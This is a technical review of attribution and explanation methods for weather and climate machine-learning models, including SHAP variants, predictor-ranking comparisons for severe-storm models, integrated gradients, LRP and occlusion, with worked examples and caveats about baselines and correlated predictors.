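KernelSHAP works for any model. It samples from the possible sets of predictors, favouring those that contain very few or nearly all of them, because these have the most weight in the result. For each set, it fills in the missing predictors with values from a background sample of real cases and averages the model's outputs. It then fits a weighted linear regression to these averages, and the coefficients are the SHAP values. In its standard form it assumes that the predictors are independent, so it produces marginal SHAP.

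With 1,000 sets and 100 background storms, one explanation takes 100,000 model runs. This is manageable for a small model with a table of predictors but not for a global forecast model. KernelSHAP can also suit an image network if its inputs fall into a modest number of natural units. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Hunt and Harrison that reconstructed five centuries of monsoon rainfall with convolutional networks and used KernelSHAP to estimate the influence of each palaeoclimate record.

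TreeSHAP works only for decision trees and their ensembles, which makes it the natural choice for a model like ProbSevere. It uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly, without sampling sets of predictors. When a predictor is unknown, the original version of TreeSHAP follows both branches at any question about that predictor and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Because earlier questions have already sorted the cases, these shares reflect some of the correlation between predictors, but not all of it. In simulations by Aas and colleagues, TreeSHAP could be highly inaccurate as an estimate of conditional SHAP when predictors were dependent.

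TreeSHAP is "exact" only for its own definition of *v*, which varies. Janzing and colleagues noted in 2019 that the tree routine in the SHAP software had switched to marginal averages, while Higgs and colleagues describe a default mode that uses the training distribution stored in the trees. TreeSHAP values from two studies may therefore be different quantities.

DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values for neural networks by passing credit backwards from the output through each layer to the inputs. This is much faster than running the network for thousands of sets of inputs, so it is practical for image networks with thousands of input values. DeepSHAP assumes that the inputs are independent, and it approximates how the layers combine by treating each as linear between the actual input and a reference input, so the values also depend on the chosen reference.

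Users can check any of these approximations against local accuracy, which requires the SHAP values and the average forecast to add up to the prediction. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction* (2024) describes a model of rapid intensification in tropical cyclones whose SHAP values added up to slightly less than the predicted probability, with a gap that grew as the probability rose. Leaving the average forecast out of the sum would explain a constant gap but not a growing one, so approximation error is a likely cause.

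### Pruning and grouping correlated predictors

The simplest way to deal with correlated predictors is to remove near-duplicates before training. Hunt and Turner (2023), in *Using interpretable gradient-boosted decision-tree ensembles to uncover novel dynamical relationships*, did this in a study of low-pressure systems, the main source of rain in the South Asian monsoon. They trained boosted trees on 242 systems to predict properties such as rainfall and survival over land, and explained the models with TreeSHAP.

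They first removed six predictors that shared more than half their variance with another predictor, a correlation above about 0.71. (Higgs and colleagues give the threshold as a correlation of 0.5.) They kept two highly correlated pairs because the predictors in each pair described different physical properties. They then trained a separate model on each of the remaining 37 predictors and substituted each of the other predictors as its input. If the substitute reproduced at least half the variance of the original output, they dropped whichever of the two predictors had the smaller average SHAP value in the full model.

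Pruning makes the credits easier to read, but the credit given to a surviving predictor also covers the predictors removed in its favor. Hunt and Turner dropped the calendar year because it was correlated with surface temperature and humidity, so some of the credit given to temperature may belong to other long-term changes. The second pruning step also chooses what to remove using the unpruned model's SHAP values, which correlation had already distorted. Correlations below the threshold remain after pruning.

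Ford, Brunner and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable feature incorporation machine-learning framework for flood magnitude estimation*, used a looser rule, removing a predictor only if the others could explain more than 90% of its variance. Pruning hardly affected the accuracy of their model for the whole UK, with the share of variance it explained falling from 0.84 to 0.83. This suggests that the removed predictors were redundant for prediction, but it is little evidence of whether the division of credit among the remaining ones is unique.

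Grouping keeps all the predictors and gives each correlated set a single credit. In the example, treating x₁ and x₂ as one player gives instability a credit of 2.0 and shear 0.6 in both models, with both marginal and conditional SHAP. The results agree because the two instability measures are always added or removed together. *A Machine Learning Explainability Tutorial for Atmospheric Sciences* uses models for severe weather, freezing roads and lightning to show the harm correlated predictors cause, and recommends grouping them.

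Fewer players also means less computation. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) applies Shapley values to small models that estimate cyclone intensity from a global model's output and from observed storm data. One of its analyses treats these two sources as groups, so there are only four sets to evaluate. As with grouped shuffling, the result does not show which of the global model's fields matters. Grouping can also hide opposing effects. If one member adds 3 to the forecast and another subtracts 3, the group's Shapley value is about zero.

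A more ambitious remedy is to calculate conditional SHAP properly. Aas and colleagues do this by estimating the joint distribution of the predictors. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) instead trains a second model, either to fill in realistic missing values or to predict *v* directly. The explanation depends on how well that second model works, and it has the least training data for rare storms, for which forecasters most need explanations.

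### Credit in the model and causes in the weather

No version of SHAP identifies causes in the atmosphere, though readers may think the "interventional" version does because of its name. Janzing and colleagues state explicitly that the intervention is on the program's inputs, not on the weather.

Ford and colleagues trained random forests on winter floods in 134 UK river catchments with little human influence, and calculated SHAP values for floods from 2011 to 2021. When they averaged the size of the values over all floods, the top predictor in the national model was the aridity index, which measures how dry a catchment's long-term climate is. Rain on the day of the flood came next, followed by rain on the day before.

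Aridity's higher rank means that it moved the model's estimates further from their average than the day's rain did. It does not mean that rain matters less than climate when a river floods. The aridity index is the same for every flood in a catchment, so it cannot explain why one flood there is larger than another. It ranks high because the data combine many catchments, and the model has to tell wet ones from dry ones.

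The accuracy figures support this reading. In the south-west, the regional model explained 82% of the variance when all floods were pooled. Within individual catchments, the equivalent score ranged from −0.94 to 0.69, where a negative score is worse than always predicting the catchment's average flood. A forecaster watching one river needs to distinguish between its floods, and the model was much worse at this than at distinguishing between rivers.

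Ford and colleagues warn that SHAP values represent associations, not direct causes. Yet they also conclude from these values that the models capture "physically consistent mechanisms governing flood magnitudes", which is a stronger claim than the values can support. Ford is more cautious in a blog post for the European Geosciences Union, *What machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods*, which says that the most important predictors could change with the other predictors included, the spatial scale or the explanation method, and that some, such as latitude and longitude, may only stand in for regional patterns.

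Hunt and Turner's monsoon study ran into the same problem, and their follow-up is a good example of how to handle it. In their model, more water vapour over the monsoon region generally went with a shorter predicted survival over land. If this relationship were causal, moisture would weaken the storms, although moist air should feed them. The team plotted the SHAP values against water vapour, coloured each point by the upper-level wind, and saw that the moistest conditions mostly occurred with strong wind shear, which tends to keep strong systems from forming. At low moisture with weak shear, and at very high moisture, more water vapour went with longer survival.

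In Hunt and Turner's model of peak intensity, stronger systems were also, surprisingly, associated with cooler seas. They suggest that a strong monsoon trough both intensifies the systems and cools the Bay of Bengal, through river runoff and upwelling. If so, a forecaster who read the SHAP value for sea temperature as a causal effect would wrongly expect a cooler sea to strengthen the next storm. SHAP values alone could not show whether cooler seas strengthen storms or only accompany them, so Hunt and Turner had to draw on knowledge of the monsoon, and they leave the question to further research.

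## How far predictor rankings agree for severe-storm models

A developer can rank a hail model's predictors by importance by shuffling them, averaging their SHAP values or reading off the model's coefficients. The main comparison of these rankings on weather models is a pair of 2022 preprints by Flora, Potvin and colleagues. *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1* measured how often the rankings agree. Part 2, the source of the reflectivity example above, tested which rankings are faithful.

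### Four models and eleven ranking methods

Three of the four models estimate whether a storm will produce a tornado, severe hail or severe wind. Their predictors come from the Warn-on-Forecast System, an experimental set of physics-based forecasts that extend up to six hours ahead on a 3 km grid. For each 30-minute storm track in forecasts from 2017 to 2019, the team computed 113 predictors describing the storm, its surroundings and the shape of the track. A separate logistic regression for each hazard turns a weighted sum of these predictors into a probability. The fourth model is a random forest that uses 30 predictors to estimate whether a road surface is below freezing. Roadside sensors measured the true temperatures over two winters.

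The team applied nine ranking methods to the storm models and ten to the road model:

| Method | What the score measures | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling (single-pass and multi-pass, each backward and forward) | Skill lost or recovered | Importance |
| SAGE | Shapley share of the model's skill | Importance |
| Gini importance (road model only) | How well tree splits on the predictor separate frozen from unfrozen roads | Importance |
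| SHAP | Average size of the SHAP values | Relevance |
| LIME | Average size of the coefficients in simple models fitted around single cases | Relevance |
| Accumulated local effects (ALE) | How much the predictor's effect curve varies | Relevance |
| Tree interpreter (road model only) | Average size of the credits along the path through each tree | Relevance |
| Regression coefficients (storm models only) | Coefficient size times the predictor's spread | Relevance |

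Importance is a predictor's contribution to the model's skill, so measuring it requires observed outcomes. Relevance is its contribution to the output, whether or not the output is right. *A Machine Learning Explainability Tutorial for Atmospheric Sciences*, which the same team published in 2024, shows how far the two can differ. In the road model, the number of days from 10 January ties for most relevant predictor but is less than half as important as the most important one. A date far from midwinter greatly lowers the probability of a frozen road, but the date cannot identify the nights when a cold front arrives.

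LIME explains one forecast by making altered copies of the case, running the model on them, and fitting a linear regression that gives the closest copies the most weight. The team used 2,500 copies per case. For SHAP they used Owen values, a variant that accounts for groups of correlated predictors, so their SHAP results may not hold for versions that treat predictors as independent.

### Accumulated local effects and tree interpreter

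An effect curve shows how a model's average output changes over the range of one predictor. Partial dependence, the older way to draw it, sets a predictor such as wind shear to the same value in every case, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values. Like shuffling, this creates unrealistic inputs, because storms from calm environments get extreme shear.

ALE uses small steps instead. The analyst divides shear into narrow bins, such as 10 to 12 metres per second, and takes only the storms in that bin. The analyst runs the model on them twice, with shear set first to 10 and then to 12, and averages the difference. Adding up these averages from the lowest bin upwards gives the curve:

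$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(x) = \int_{\min(x_j)}^{x} \mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\Big|\,x_j = z\right] dz - c$$

The derivative is the change in the output *f* per unit change in predictor *j*. E averages that derivative over cases where the predictor equals *z*, and *c* shifts the curve so that its mean is zero. The calculation never changes a storm's shear by more than one bin width, so most inputs stay realistic.

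The team ranked predictors by the standard deviation of their ALE curves. In the earlier model 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.6x₃, the curves are straight lines with slopes of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so shear ranks first, as it did with shuffling. ALE avoids most unrealistic inputs, but it still splits the effect of instability between two duplicate predictors.

Tree interpreter follows one case down a decision tree and credits each change in the event frequency to the predictor used at that split. Suppose that 40% of all training cases have a frozen road. The share rises to 80% among cases with a surface temperature below freezing, and to 90% among those that also have a low dewpoint. For a case that meets both conditions, surface temperature is credited with 40 percentage points and dewpoint with 10. For a forest, the analyst averages the credits over all trees. This older method lacks the consistency of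 Shapley values.

In part 1, tree interpreter's effect curves were nearly identical to SHAP's, but its ranking was closest to that of Gini importance, which is known to be biased when predictors are correlated. The team recommended further study of tree interpreter, partly because it was fast. By 2024 they considered the method unnecessary, since exact Shapley values for trees can be computed in about the same time.

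### Similar lists in a different order

Part 1 adapts two measures from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022): how many predictors two top-ten lists share, and how many have the same rank in both. On average, two methods shared six of their top ten predictors, while two random lists from 113 predictors would share fewer than one. But the methods agreed on the ranks of only two or three, even though Flora and colleagues counted ranks that differed by one as matching.

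For the tornado model, both backward shuffling methods ranked the north–south wind near the ground first, but their top predictor is always the same by construction. ALE ranked the length of the storm track first, and all the other methods ranked rotation in the lowest 2 km first. Flora and colleagues found all these rankings physically plausible, so an expert who saw only one would have had little reason to question it.

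The effect curves agreed much better. ALE, SHAP, LIME and tree interpreter gave similar curves. Partial dependence differed most, especially for the storm models, whose predictors are more strongly correlated. The agreement score is one minus the typical difference between two curves, and it isn't scaled for the size of the effect. Curves that change the probability by only a few percentage points therefore nearly always score well, even if their shapes differ.

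The curves diverged mainly where there were few cases. At high values of low-level rotation, ALE showed a larger effect on tornado probability than SHAP did, and the observed tornado frequency supported ALE. Forecasters most need reliable explanations for these storms, which are rare in the data.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this count of shared ranks for severe-storm models. The closest recent comparison on a table of weather predictors is in *XALIGN*, by Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026). They trained a random forest on 2,148 events to predict whether cloud ice appeared in a weather model, in observations, or in both. TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME showed the same general pattern and differed only in intensity. However, they judged this by eye, and they compared effects across each predictor's range rather than rankings. Those effects also agreed well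 in the 2022 study, so the result gives little evidence about whether rankings agree.

### Testing the rankings on retrained models

The true ranking for a real storm model is unknown, so part 2 uses an indirect test of faithfulness. Flora and colleagues drew 5,000 random subsets of the predictors, trained a new model on each and measured its skill. For each ranking method, they then summed the scores it gave the predictors in each subset. If the scores are faithful, subsets with higher totals should produce more skilful models.

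This test has two weaknesses. Larger subsets tend to have both higher total scores and more skill, so even a method that gave every predictor the same score would appear to do fairly well, and only the differences between methods are informative. The test also uses retrained models, so it partly measures which predictors carry information about the weather instead of which ones the original model uses. The original hail model did depend on reflectivity between 3 and 5 km to offset other predictors, but a method that correctly gave it a high score could do worse on the test. Flora and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not fully measure either kind of importance.

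Before the team removed correlated predictors, most methods performed about equally well. SHAP was among the best on all four datasets and SAGE was the worst, although both use Shapley values. According to the abstract of part 2, relevance methods were generally more faithful than permutation methods at this stage. That is fair for the permutation methods as a group, but in the detailed results ordinary backward single-pass shuffling was also among the most faithful methods, especially for roads.

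The team then removed many of the strongly correlated predictors by hand and used a regression that sets the coefficients of redundant predictors to zero. This cut the storm predictors from 113 to about 30 or fewer and the road predictors from 30 to 11, with little change in skill. Ordinary shuffling was then the most faithful method according to the abstract, but in the detailed results it was one of a leading group that included SHAP and the regression coefficients. Backward multi-pass shuffling, which is meant to account for related predictors, was among the worst.

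A second test gave less consistent results. The team trained models on each method's top 15 and bottom 15 predictors and compared their skill. LIME was best at separating useful from useless predictors for hail, and forward multi-pass shuffling was best for wind. SHAP did poorly for wind despite its good results in the first test. A developer can't assume that the most faithful method for one hazard will be the best for another.

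### What removing predictors changed

The spread of ranks among methods also fell after the reduction, by a factor of 2 to 10 according to the abstract. The factor of 10 comes from hail, where the team's measure of spread dropped from 30.14 to 2.82, largely because the methods agreed better on the top two predictors. For the other three datasets, the spread fell by a factor of 2 to 3. Shorter lists could account for much of this improvement, because the number of possible ranks fell by a similar factor for roads and by more for storms. Flora and colleagues expected shorter lists to reduce the spread somewhat but thought other factors also contributed.

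Removing predictors also changes the model that the ranking describes. The original tornado and wind models relied largely on wind and rotation near the ground. The reduced models relied more on hail size, reflectivity and mid-level conditions, yet performed about as well. If forecasters use the original model, the clearer ranking from the reduced model does not explain the forecasts they see.

This problem also occurs outside weather. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models with equivalent predictions on 20 datasets, including census data. In 76.8% of pairs, the models differed in at least one of their top three predictors.

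### Different questions and wrong answers

Predictor rankings can differ even when both methods work correctly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, handle missing predictors the same way, use the same baseline and have small numerical errors before treating a difference as a real disagreement. Shuffling and SHAP fail the first check because shuffling explains the model's skill, while SHAP explains its forecast.

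An input's average importance and its effect at different values can both be useful to know. Erickson, McGovern and Hill (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Probabilistic Nowcasting of Radar Reflectivity in Tornadic Storms*, trained a network to predict radar images for the half hour after a tornado forms. Shuffling the images from the last 2 to 10 minutes before the tornado increased the error about seven times as much as shuffling either of the next most important groups of inputs. One of these groups combined temperature, dewpoint and winds. The accumulated local effects (ALE) curve for temperature was nearly flat over most of its range, but showed a much larger effect at extreme values. A forecaster who knew only the group's average importance could underestimate the effect of temperature on an unusual day.

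Flora and colleagues conclude that the methods in the 2022 comparison disagree partly because they differ in accuracy, not only because they answer different questions. Tree interpreter and Gini importance, for example, did poorly in the faithfulness test on the road model. If different questions explained all the disagreement, importance and relevance methods should agree with each other much less than methods do overall, but the average agreement was about the same.

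Interactions between predictors may also cause the methods to disagree. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement to how methods handle interactions and correlated predictors, and proposes dividing the data into regions where these have little influence. The storm results fit this explanation because the methods agreed more on ranks for wind and roads, where interactions were weaker, than for tornadoes and hail.

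### Averaging the rankings

Part 1 advises developers to combine several methods by taking each predictor's median rank and showing the spread around it. This limits the influence of one unusual ranking, but the methods are not independent. Four of the nine used for storms are versions of shuffling. In all three storm models, SAGE and forward single-pass shuffling also gave each of the top ten predictors the same rank to within one place, so the median largely counts the same ranking twice.

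The median can also hide useful differences between rankings, as it does for the 3–5 km reflectivity in the hail model. A developer who saw only that it tied for first place would conclude that it was a strong sign of hail. The wide spread of its ranks gives the developer a reason to check the effect curve, which shows that the relationship is backwards.

Leaving out less faithful methods only sometimes makes the rankings agree more closely. With the original predictors, the three most faithful methods had 0.20 times the spread of a typical set of three for hail and 0.68 times for tornadoes, but there was no real improvement for wind or roads. Choosing those three also required the test with 5,000 retrained models.

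Ranking groups of predictors avoids having to order near-duplicates. In part 1, the group describing the storm itself was the most important for all three hazards. The group describing the environment added little skill by itself, but removing it from the full model reduced skill by more than that. This suggests the models use the environment mainly to interpret the storm measurements. The team's free software package, scikit-explain, can compute these group scores, and its *Comparing Feature Ranking Methods* shows how to plot several rankings side by side.

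Some uses of explanations, such as finding input errors, do not depend on the exact order of the predictors. In an example from *A Machine Learning Explainability Tutorial for Atmospheric Sciences*, the road model gives a 40% chance of freezing in northern Michigan when the probability should be close to 100%. The SHAP values show surface temperature lowering the probability by eight percentage points, and the input turns out to be 29°C because of a unit error. The team reports finding real unit errors in its near-operational storm models this way.

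## How attribution maps are computed

Explanations of image networks and global forecast models are usually heatmaps over the input grid. Strictly, a saliency map shows sensitivities and an attribution map shows attributions, but papers often use the two terms interchangeably.

### Reducing the forecast to one number

Every method in this section explains a single number, written f(x), where x stands for all the input values. A tornado network already produces one number, but for a model that produces a map, the analyst must first choose a target, such as the value at one grid point or the mean rain over a region. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) describes software that offers both choices for Aurora, a global AI weather model from Microsoft. In the paper's example, the target is the mean humidity about 1.5 km above sea level in a box around Zurich.

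Attributions for a regional average can miss effects that cancel within the region. Suppose that a stronger west wind would move a band of rain from the western half of a region to the eastern half. The regional mean stays the same, so the wind receives no attribution, even though it affects which towns flood. Adding up attributions over several outputs can also hide which output each input affects. Higgs and colleagues found this when they explained a small network trained on the Lorenz-63 equations, a chaotic system with three variables, x, y and z. When they summed the sizes of the attributions over all three outputs, y looked important in general, but the separate results showed that it mattered largely through its effect on the forecast of z.

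Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn (2020), in *Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications*, warn that if the user of an image-producing network doesn't specify an output pixel, the analysis typically still runs without an error message. The software then treats the pixels as if they were probabilities of different classes, which makes the heatmap meaningless.

### Gradients and saturation

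The gradient method, which produces saliency maps in the strict sense, calculates

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

for each input value *i*. This is the change in the output per unit change in that value, with all the others fixed. The analyst runs the model forward once and then passes derivatives back from the output to the inputs, as the training software does when it adjusts the network. One backward pass gives the whole map, and an adjoint does the same for a physics-based model. The units are those of the output divided by those of the input, such as millimetres of rain per degree, so temperature and humidity maps are comparable only after scaling. The real atmosphere also rarely warms at one grid point and nowhere else, so the value at a single pixel describes the network's formula better than it describes any possible change in the weather.

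A function with one input shows what the gradient can miss. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x).$$

In a simple version of the earlier tornado example, let x be the strength of a storm's rotation and f the tornado probability, which equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although rotation is the only reason the probability is 1 instead of 0. This is saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) defines as the flattening of the model's output around the input. Probabilities also flatten near 0 and 100%, so the most confident forecasts can have the faintest saliency maps. Analysts can avoid part of the problem by explaining the network's raw score, before the last step converts it to a probability.

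Gradient maps also tend to be speckled. In deep networks, the gradients at neighbouring points can become almost unrelated, a problem known as gradient shattering. The smoothed gradient, or SmoothGrad, adds random noise *e* to the input *m* times and averages the gradients:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x+e_j}$$

In the rotation example at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 1 pushes about 16% of the copies below x = 1, where the slope is 1, so the smoothed gradient is about 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.3 it is practically zero, so the result depends on the user's choice of noise level. Hilburn, Ebert-Uphoff and Miller (2020), in *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator*, averaged 100 copies with a noise level of 1.0, as large as the whole range of their inputs, to find out how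 far the network's response generally extends around an output pixel. Someone explaining a particular storm would need much less noise, because that much would hide most of the storm.

Smoothing does not guarantee a readable map. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) maps how a rain forecast around Paris responds to upper-level wind. The plain gradient gave scattered noise, the smoothed gradient was still fragmented, and at a longer lead time neither had a stable pattern. The comparison is visual, covers one event, and is used to introduce a rival method.

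### What a zero means in weather data

Multiplying the gradient by the input value turns a sensitivity into a contribution, in the units of the output:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model, this product is exactly what each input adds to the output compared with an input of zero. For other models, it is an approximation that uses only the slope at the actual input, so the saturation problem remains. In the rotation example, the result at x = 2 is 2 × 0 = 0.

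At x = 0 the result is also 0, for a different reason. The slope there is 1, so the output would respond to any change in x, but multiplying the slope by an input of zero gives an attribution of zero. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, call methods that multiply by the input in this way "ignorant to zero input". They trained a network to decide whether circular or square frames cover more of an image, with pixels of 1 in the frames and 0 elsewhere. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer so that its output for each image stayed the same. The frames now consisted of zeros, and the input-times-gradient map highlighted only their edges. Converting temperatures from kelvin to degrees Celsius likewise subtracts a constant from every value.

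Developers usually standardise weather data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A zero then stands for average conditions, and the map shows the effect of departures from average. Meteorologists often want this, but it can mislead. If a place's normal January temperature is just below freezing, that temperature allows snow to fall, yet the map attributes almost none of a snow forecast to it.

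The meaning of zero also depends on which mean the developer subtracts. The tropical ocean at its usual temperature has a large positive value if the developer subtracts one global mean, but a value close to zero if each grid point has its own seasonal mean. Other scalings give zero a different meaning. In two of the infrared channels that Hilburn and colleagues used, zero stands for 300 K, which is typical of warm ground under a clear sky.

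An input of zero rightly gets zero credit if the user wants to know how the forecast differs from the one for an all-zero input. But this baseline is fixed and implicit in the method, and the user may have a different comparison in mind.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The user chooses a baseline x′, and the method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

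$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

In practice, the analyst creates a series of inputs that move from x′ to x in equal steps, calculates the gradient at each, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between x and x′. Sundararajan and colleagues report needing 20 to 300 gradient calculations. *Calibrating Attribution Proxies for Reward Allocation in Participatory Weather Sensing* (2026) uses 50 steps for weather data, with the climatological mean of each variable as x′.

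In the rotation example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives rotation a credit of 1. With a baseline of 1, the slope is 0 along the whole path, so the credit is 0, which is also correct for that baseline.

| Method | Result at x = 2 | Result at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
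| Smoothed gradient, noise of 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Input times gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 1 | 0 | −1 |

The right-hand column shows that integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 also assigns zero attribution to an input of 0. With a baseline of 1, the attribution is −1, which means that the lack of rotation lowers the probability by 1.

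The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. It corresponds to the local accuracy of SHAP values and allows the same check on numerical error. For Aurora, Koprolin and colleagues found that the sum was off by about 1% or less in most cases.

Completeness fixes the total credit but not each input's share. Suppose a model's output is the smaller of two inputs, moisture and ascent, perhaps because rain needs both. If moisture is 1, ascent is 3 and the baseline is zero for both, integrated gradients gives all the credit to moisture, since it is the smaller value at every point on the path. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same function but not the weather example, concede that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

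The sign of an attribution is also easy to misread. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) uses the model x₁ − x₂ with inputs of 1 and −1. From a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns +1 to both inputs, because each raised the output by 1. The gradient is +1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so increasing x₂ would lower the output. A positive patch over unusually cool air on a rain forecast's attribution map may therefore mean that the cool air increased the predicted rain, not that warming the air would increase it further.

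The blended inputs may also be unrealistic. Halfway between the climatological mean and a hurricane, every field has half the hurricane's departure from normal, a combination that may not occur in any real storm. Higgs and colleagues warn that the path can add unrealistic sensitivities even when both ends are physical states.

### One temperature network and four baselines

*Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) gives the clearest demonstration of how much the baseline matters. It used 80 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100, all from the same climate model but with different natural variability. A small network took a 10,512-pixel map of annual temperature from one simulation and estimated the global mean temperature averaged over all 80. To do this well, it had to separate the warming common to all the simulations from chance fluctuations such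 as an El Niño. Its average error on simulations it had not seen was about 0.07°C.

The team then explained one estimate, 15.4°C for the year 2022 in one simulation, using four baselines.

| Baseline | Network's output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with most of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Most latitudes between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
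| Mean of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Mean of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

The network and the 2022 map were the same each time, but each baseline gave a different comparison. With the pre-industrial baseline, the attribution map shows which regions led the network to estimate a warmer world in 2022 than in the nineteenth century. With the 2025 baseline, it shows which regions led the network to estimate a slightly cooler world in 2022 than in 2025. The Himalayas are prominent with the pre-industrial baseline but not with the 0°C baseline, so a scientist who saw only the 0°C attribution map could easily overlook them.

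Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute this to the network's simple structure and the nearly linear task, so the agreement may not hold for a large weather model.

Some of their physical interpretations are better supported than others. The 2025 map contained a strong El Niño-type pattern in the tropical Pacific, and neither method highlighted it. This is consistent with the network having learned to ignore natural variability, as its task required. From the zero-baseline map, they conclude that the network has learned that heat in the tropics and subtropics keeps the globe above 0°C. But that map at least partly reflects how integrated gradients is calculated. The method multiplies the average slope at each place by the temperature there in degrees Celsius, so warm places get more credit even if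 the network weights every place equally. With temperatures in kelvin and a baseline of absolute zero, the contrast between the tropics and the poles would be much smaller.

For weather forecasts, Higgs and colleagues suggest baselines such as a climatological mean that varies by day, a reference forecast, or another ensemble member. If a storm comes ashore in one ensemble member but stays at sea in another, a forecaster who wants to know why could use the second member as the baseline for the first. A comparison with the climatological mean would mostly explain why there is a storm at all.

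### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the output itself and divides it among the neurons, the network's computing units, one layer at a time until it reaches the input. Each neuron adds up weighted values from the layer below. If *aⱼ* is the value of a lower neuron and *wⱼₖ* is its weight in the sum for an upper neuron *k*, its contribution is *zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ*. The basic rule, called the z-rule, passes down the upper neuron's share, or relevance *Rₖ*, in proportion to these contributions:

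$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

Other rules change the proportions. The alpha-beta rule treats positive contributions *z⁺* and negative contributions *z⁻* separately:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left(\alpha\,\frac{z^+_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z^+_{j'k}} - \beta\,\frac{z^-_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z^-_{j'k}}\right)R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Some papers write the β term with a plus sign, but this doesn't change the most common version, α = 1 and β = 0. An example for comparing the rules is an upper neuron with a relevance of 2 that receives contributions of +3 and −1 from two lower neurons with positive values.

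| Rule | How it divides the relevance | Share of the +3 | Share of the −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | In proportion to the contributions | 3 | −1 |
| Epsilon (here 0.5) | As z, with a small number added to the denominator to keep it away from zero | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| Alpha-beta (1, 0) | Among positive contributions only | 2 | 0 |
| Gamma (here 1) | As z, after multiplying positive weights by 1 + gamma | 2.4 | −0.4 |
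| Flat | Equally, whatever the contributions | 1 | 1 |

The shares add up to 2 under every rule except epsilon, which loses some relevance in exchange for stability. In networks with the common max(0, ·) units, the z-rule gives the same map as input times gradient, so it has the same problems with saturation and zeros. The version with α = 1 and β = 0 produces smoother maps but cannot separate evidence for an outcome from evidence against it, because it gives every input the sign of the output. Higgs and colleagues point out that weather often reflects a balance of opposing processes, which this rule distorts, though it may suit finding what drives an extreme event.

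Analysts often combine rules. Mamalakis and colleagues describe a composite that uses the z-rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below. Adding the flat rule in the lowest layers makes the map coarser, but because that rule does not depend on the input values, inputs whose value is zero can receive credit.

Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP because two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still have different LRP maps. The maps can differ because the shares depend on how each network arranges its calculation internally. An analyst who wants to know how the forecast depends on the weather would not want the map to change with these internal details.

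### Occlusion and Grad-CAM

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model. The analyst covers one patch *p* of the input with a replacement value *r*, runs the model again, and records the change:

$$R_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with patch } p \text{ set to } r)$$

Repeating this for each patch gives a map and takes one model run per patch. In the rotation example at x = 2, replacing x with 0 gives 1 and replacing it with 1 gives 0, so the replacement value acts as a baseline. In a 2023 study that Higgs and colleagues review, Ham and colleagues covered patches of rainfall maps to explain a network that estimates global mean temperature from the maps. The regions that stood out were consistent with those from SHAP and integrated gradients.

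Covering one patch at a time can miss storms when either one alone is enough to produce the output. Suppose the rotation function adds the strengths of two storm cells and caps the sum at 1, and each cell has a strength of 1. Removing either cell alone leaves the output at 1, so both get an attribution of zero. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives each cell 0.5. RISE, a related method, covers many random parts of the input at once and averages the results. For the humidity forecast over Zurich, Koprolin and colleagues found that RISE highlighted regions similar to those from integrated gradients.

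Covering a patch also makes the input unrealistic. A square of constant temperature in a satellite image has sharp edges, so a network that has learned to associate sharp cloud edges with heavy rain may respond to the edges of the patch instead of the missing cloud.

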